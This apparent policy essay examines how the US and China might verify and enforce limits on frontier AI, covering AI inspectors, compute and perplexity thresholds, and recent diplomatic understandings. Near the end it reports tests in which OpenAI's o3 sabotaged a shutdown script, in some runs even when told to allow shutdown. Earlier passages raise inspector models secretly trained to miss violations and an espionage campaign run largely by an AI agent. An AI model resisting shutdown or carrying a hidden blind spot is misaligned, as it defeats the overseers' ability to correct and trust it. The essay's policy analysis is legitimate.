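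The last three of Baker and colleagues' layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They need little new technology and are the closest to ready. They are also the main way to check a research ban, because a new algorithm, unlike a data center, can't be seen from outside. MIRI estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the banned research, few enough to interview. How well whistleblowing and interviews work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A government running a secret project would choose a small, loyal staff and could punish anyone who talked. Intelligence work does not need the other side's permission, but its findings are hard to show to anyone else.

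### AI inspectors

Every method that looks inside a data center risks exposing trade or military secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose using AI inspectors. The host would load an inspecting AI onto a sealed computer on its own premises and give it the code, the training records and perhaps the model. The AI would report only whether the work complied, and the two sides would then wipe the machine. Current models can probably read this material well enough, since Claude now leads much of Anthropic's own research.

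It is difficult to build verification tools that both countries can trust. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that run only programs both sides have approved and keep the data hidden from both. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand attacks by a state. They also think an AI trusted by both sides could check complex claims without revealing secrets, but only if AI technology develops favorably.

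Both governments could start from the same published model, confirm by a digital fingerprint that the copy on site is identical, and test it on code in which each had planted violations. These tests would reveal a model that is bad at inspecting code more readily than one that had been deliberately corrupted. Someone could have trained the model to overlook a particular pattern, and examining its internal numbers might not reveal this. Scher and colleagues point out more generally that nobody can be certain why an AI made a given choice.

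If each government supplied its own AI inspector, the two would not have to agree on one. A site would pass only if both inspectors cleared it, and people would visit if the inspectors disagreed. The host would still have to be sure that the foreign AI could send out only its verdict. A verdict alone is weak evidence in a dispute, because the accused government cannot see what it was based on and the accuser has no underlying evidence to show its allies. AI inspectors could reduce the number of intrusive visits, but the two governments would still need human inspectors to settle contested cases. They would also need the chip records, because the host could give the AI inspectors the wrong code.

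### What a limit should measure

Most proposals limit compute because a foreign government can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed all of these models, including some that advanced the state of the art.

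On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*: perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to the word or word fragment (the "token") that actually comes next. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log p, so a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI measures this before reinforcement learning. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (passage quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

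Developers would agree not to pass a set score until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, and would then agree on the next score. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for such limits on November 30 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Unlike compute, perplexity reflects better algorithms and data as well as more chips. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, reports that OpenAI's perplexity scores have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. A limit on compute alone could miss much of such an acceleration.

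Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own scores, but gave three objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports in detail:

- Perplexity misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same score, yet Anthropic's internal index of ability puts them at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less able, at 137 against 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
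- A developer could adjust its training to make the score worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost.
- A limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend.

OpenAI's data support the first objection. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being released nearly three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among models anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity has risen about 52 percent as fast as ability at the frontier. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a limit would at best halve the pace of progress.

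Kaplan also wants developers to track a model's overall ability after training, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last measure is closest to the red line of intelligence recursion.

All of this concerns companies that want to cooperate. Rival governments would face a further problem, because nobody can measure a model's perplexity from outside. Inspectors would need the model, proof that it was the one in use, and a test text that both sides accepted. OpenAI's test text comes from its own code. Scores from different companies are also not directly comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, which lowers its score per token and would make its models appear closer to any limit. A treaty could use compute to decide which sites inspectors may enter, and use perplexity and ability tests to decide what may happen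 inside them.

### Detection and enforcement

Verification helps little unless a rival can stop the forbidden projects it detects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival detects a forbidden project with probability 0.5 and can then stop it with probability 0.6. The project is blocked 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the time. Inspections that raise the probability of detection to 0.9 increase that to 54 percent. If the chance of stopping a detected project is only 0.2, the same inspections raise the figure from 10 percent to 18 percent.

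Even a 54 percent chance of being stopped may not be enough to deter an attempt. The state in the earlier example, which valued success at 1,000 and had to spend 20 on the attempt, would still expect to gain far more than it spent with a 46 percent chance of succeeding. Inspections might improve the odds of stopping it by giving earlier warning, but they would not be enough against a government so determined.

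Inspections do more for a government that would rather not race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race or pause, with racing carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states are nearly level and think losing control would do them little harm, both race. If they think the harm would be great enough, each does best to pause whatever the other does. Between these extremes, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears being the only one to stop. Inspections are most valuable in this middle case because they address that fear. The model does not include verification, though Roussel and colleagues note that the lack of it could block a moratorium that both states wanted.

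### Algorithmic progress and the arms control model

Any fixed limit on compute will weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without approval. Some advances come all at once, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by an estimated factor of seven.

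MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well as compute, and to let the technical body lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. The scheme needs the research ban, but inspectors can check it less well than any other part. Verifying it depends on the relevant experts being few and human. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a secret project, so interviews and whistleblowers will reveal less. Lowering the thresholds also makes hidden sites a problem again, because each reduction makes smaller facilities matter.

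A broader objection is that arms control is a poor model for AI, because a missile has one use and belongs to a government, whereas AI chips serve ordinary customers and mostly belong to companies. The reply is that nuclear inspectors already work in a civilian industry, and that advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Baker and colleagues add that a severe shock can make rivals cooperate quickly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

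That reply works for chips but not for the models trained on them, which anyone with access can copy. It also doesn't address how much failure a treaty can tolerate. Four countries have built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is still widely considered a success. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI treaty could not tolerate even one superintelligence. They therefore want the halt to begin before anyone trains an AI that can automate much of AI research. Once such an AI exists, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be far more intrusive. At the pace of automation Anthropic has reported, there may be little time left to adopt the less intrusive version.

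## What the two governments want and have agreed

No agreement between the United States and China limits the AI that either country may build, and none lets either inspect the other's data centers. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their leaders reportedly reached two further understandings in Shenzhen in November, but the only evidence is one American official's remarks and a press report.

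### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. AI played little visible part in the first meeting. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's official summary explicitly mentioned the rivalry over technology.

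The US and China began talks on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, from the state broadcaster 央视新闻, names Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the heads of the two sides. Because the dialogue started among the people who negotiate tariffs, a trade dispute could easily interrupt it.

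After Xi's state visit, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published Beijing's text, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), in which AI is the seventh of the eight points. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which are nearly identical. They establish a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. Neither passage sets a limit, provides for inspection or defines an incident.

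The two governments' wording differs in two places. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese government promised it "in" November. The White House also calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese text has "AI". The White House said both sides had agreed to adopt the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake (IANS, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). The term means AI in general, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" need not deal with superintelligence in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense.

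It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On October 8, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning would not give a date and referred the question to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. IANS took the White House to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. The official Chinese account of that meeting, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says both men mentioned AI but records no session of the dialogue. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month, though in a photo caption that may have repeated old information. Both governments kept their promise if the leaders' conversation counts as the exchange, but none of these accounts shows that officials worked through an agenda, if that was required.

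The evidence for the two Shenzhen understandings is weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" without specifying any. It also reports that the leaders agreed to maintain their tariff truce, but a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), suggests that the truce was still to be settled in December. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about the article's guardrails claim too.

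The second understanding comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on November 20 that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then spoke more narrowly of "major" operations. Only the narrower version would let armies use AI to pick individual targets. The Chinese account contains neither version, only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. A week later, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in their official summaries.

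| | Who has confirmed it | Limit on building AI | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Both governments | None | None |
| Incident channel (September) | Both governments | None | None |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent | None, only on use | None announced |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | BigGo Finance's report | Unspecified | Unspecified |

### How a warning channel works

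Washington and Moscow took early confidence-building steps that did not remove any missiles. In 1963 they set up a direct line, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

AI makes it harder to tell who is behind an attack. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the work against about thirty targets, and broke into roughly four of them. A victim could have found an American model acting on Chinese orders. An agent that had escaped its developer's control might leave much the same traces, even though nobody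 had ordered the attack.

Imagine that Chinese officials find an American AI agent inside a power company's network and think an attack and an accident equally likely. Washington then calls to say that the agent has escaped from a laboratory. If Washington would make that call in 80 percent of real accidents, and in 20 percent of attacks as a cover story, the chance of an attack falls from 50 percent to

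0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20 percent

If Beijing instead believes Washington would use the cover story in every attack, the chance rises slightly, to 1 / (1 + 0.8), or about 56 percent. How much a warning helps depends on the sender's reputation for honesty.

Under the first assumption, the absence of a call would raise the chance of an attack to 80 percent. Officials who expect a warning that the other side never thought it had to give could therefore be more alarmed than if there were no channel. This makes the gaps in the September agreement serious. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't establish who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Either government could also decline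 a call, as Beijing did in February 2023 when the Pentagon asked for one between the defense chiefs after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Supporters see these measures as a middle path because the work can begin at once, without either side giving up a capability or admitting an inspector. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research organization, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Officials who have to decide what counts as a serious loss of control would also be partly defining a red line.

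For AI deterrence, the channel's main benefit would be fewer attacks prompted by accidents or by misreading what a data center is doing. But a government secretly running an intelligence recursion has no reason to report it, and a rival that has correctly concluded it is about to lose the race would still have reason to attack.

### Washington's position

Trump wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. Berkowitz reports that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in AI, and *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. A dialogue with Beijing doesn't contradict that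 position, since it creates no such body.

Bessent has described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems and compare methods of testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best that China could buy under license, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were building up their own supply. Greater reliance on Chinese-made chips would make a later agreement harder to verify, because inspectors could count those chips only with Beijing's cooperation.

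Pressure for restraint in Washington comes partly from the AI companies. In July more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would put outside evaluators in leading developers' laboratories, let the government block risky training, and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helped build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would write the rules to suit themselves.

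Amodei's waiting period is the proposal closest to a limit on recursion. As a domestic law, it would bind only American companies, so the United States would give up two or three months of its lead at each step unless China adopted a similar wait. But it would also put in place inspectors and records that a later agreement could use.

### Beijing's position

Chinese officials speak more readily about AI risks than Trump does. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This statement of purpose binds neither government.

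China's Foreign Ministry has publicly objected to exclusion. Asked on November 16 about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries, Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that no one should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). This objection matters for any proposed freeze, because if both powers capped training while the United States still withheld its best chips, China would be agreeing to stay behind. Beijing could reasonably ask for chips or a share of the benefits in return, but Washington has so far moved away from offering either.

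The most specific Chinese comment on binding rules concerns incident reporting. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster, draws on conversations with people involved in the negotiations but is not an official position. It recommends that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one fails to report. The commentary argues that a verbal promise is not enough. These rules would oblige each side to disclose incidents but would not restrict what it builds.

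In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's interest in pre-release testing makes this a likely area of overlap. However, such requirements would not cover the activity that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues, the use of AI for AI research, because a company can do this without ever releasing the model.

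### What the experts have agreed

Scientists from both countries have gone further in Track II dialogues, where experts or former officials meet without speaking for their governments. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, assist in making weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its ability to do any of these. In Shanghai in July 2025, the participants called for red lines that governments could verify.

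The first of these is close to the red line in MAIM, but a developer who approved each round of self-improvement could follow the scientists' rule and still cross MAIM's line by running an intelligence recursion. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed has already come close to crossing the fourth. People still chose the targets, but the AI did most of the remaining work.

None of the five appears in the September texts, though the general idea of human control does, in Xi's remarks in Shenzhen. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 lists preventing loss of control among its principles. The experts may have influenced this language, but it is common enough that it could have come from elsewhere. Official texts neither define the forbidden acts nor provide a way to detect them, and a red line can't be enforced without both.

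### The case for American dominance

Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, a research organization in Virginia, and the physicist Michael Hochberg think the United States should not seek such a text. They argue that a treaty would bind the two sides unequally, because American courts and regulators would enforce it against American companies while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other powers knew about but did not punish, and with the Soviet record on nuclear arms control.

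They also argue that China is behind in both advanced models and the hardware to run them, so any rule that slows everyone helps it catch up. They don't think inspectors could check compliance, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, which leaves nothing to count. They would instead have the United States deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise, and move as fast as it can. Bessent makes a similar argument about defense, calling the American lead the best protection against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

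The argument about unequal enforcement is strong. Suppose the United States leads by eight months and stops work under a treaty, while China secretly continues at half its normal speed. China would draw level in sixteen months. But if inspectors or spies exposed the cheating after four months and the United States resumed work, it would have lost two months of its lead. A treaty could survive some cheating if verification caught it quickly, which is hardest for small hidden sites and for research.

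The claim that nobody can inspect AI fits badly with the rest of the strategy. Dodge and Hochberg describe hardware as the most visible of the inputs they want to deny China. If Washington can track chips well enough to keep them from China, the same records can help inspectors count them. Dodge and Hochberg also concede that current controls leak, citing a review of tenders that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. They cite estimates that the advantage in these inputs will halve in five to ten years, which could equally be a reason to bargain while the advantage lasts.

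A lead may also protect less than they hope, because racing ahead speeds up any rival that can steal or imitate the best models. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

A lead also does not reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. It did so in 7 of 100 runs even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems matters a great deal, but going as quickly as possible, as they recommend, leaves the leader less time to fix them. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, an open attempt at dominance would also give China its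 strongest reason for sabotage.

### American public opinion

Americans favor restraint when pollsters ask about safety. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, taken in April and May 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development went more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. Sixty-four percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

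The two survey questions were about different things, so the gap between 80 and 64 percent does not measure the effect of wording. The first was about "rules," which could mean little more than privacy law, while the second was about a halt on the most powerful systems. Neither question required respondents to weigh a treaty with China against the chance that China would cheat, which is where Dodge and Hochberg disagree with those who want an agreement.
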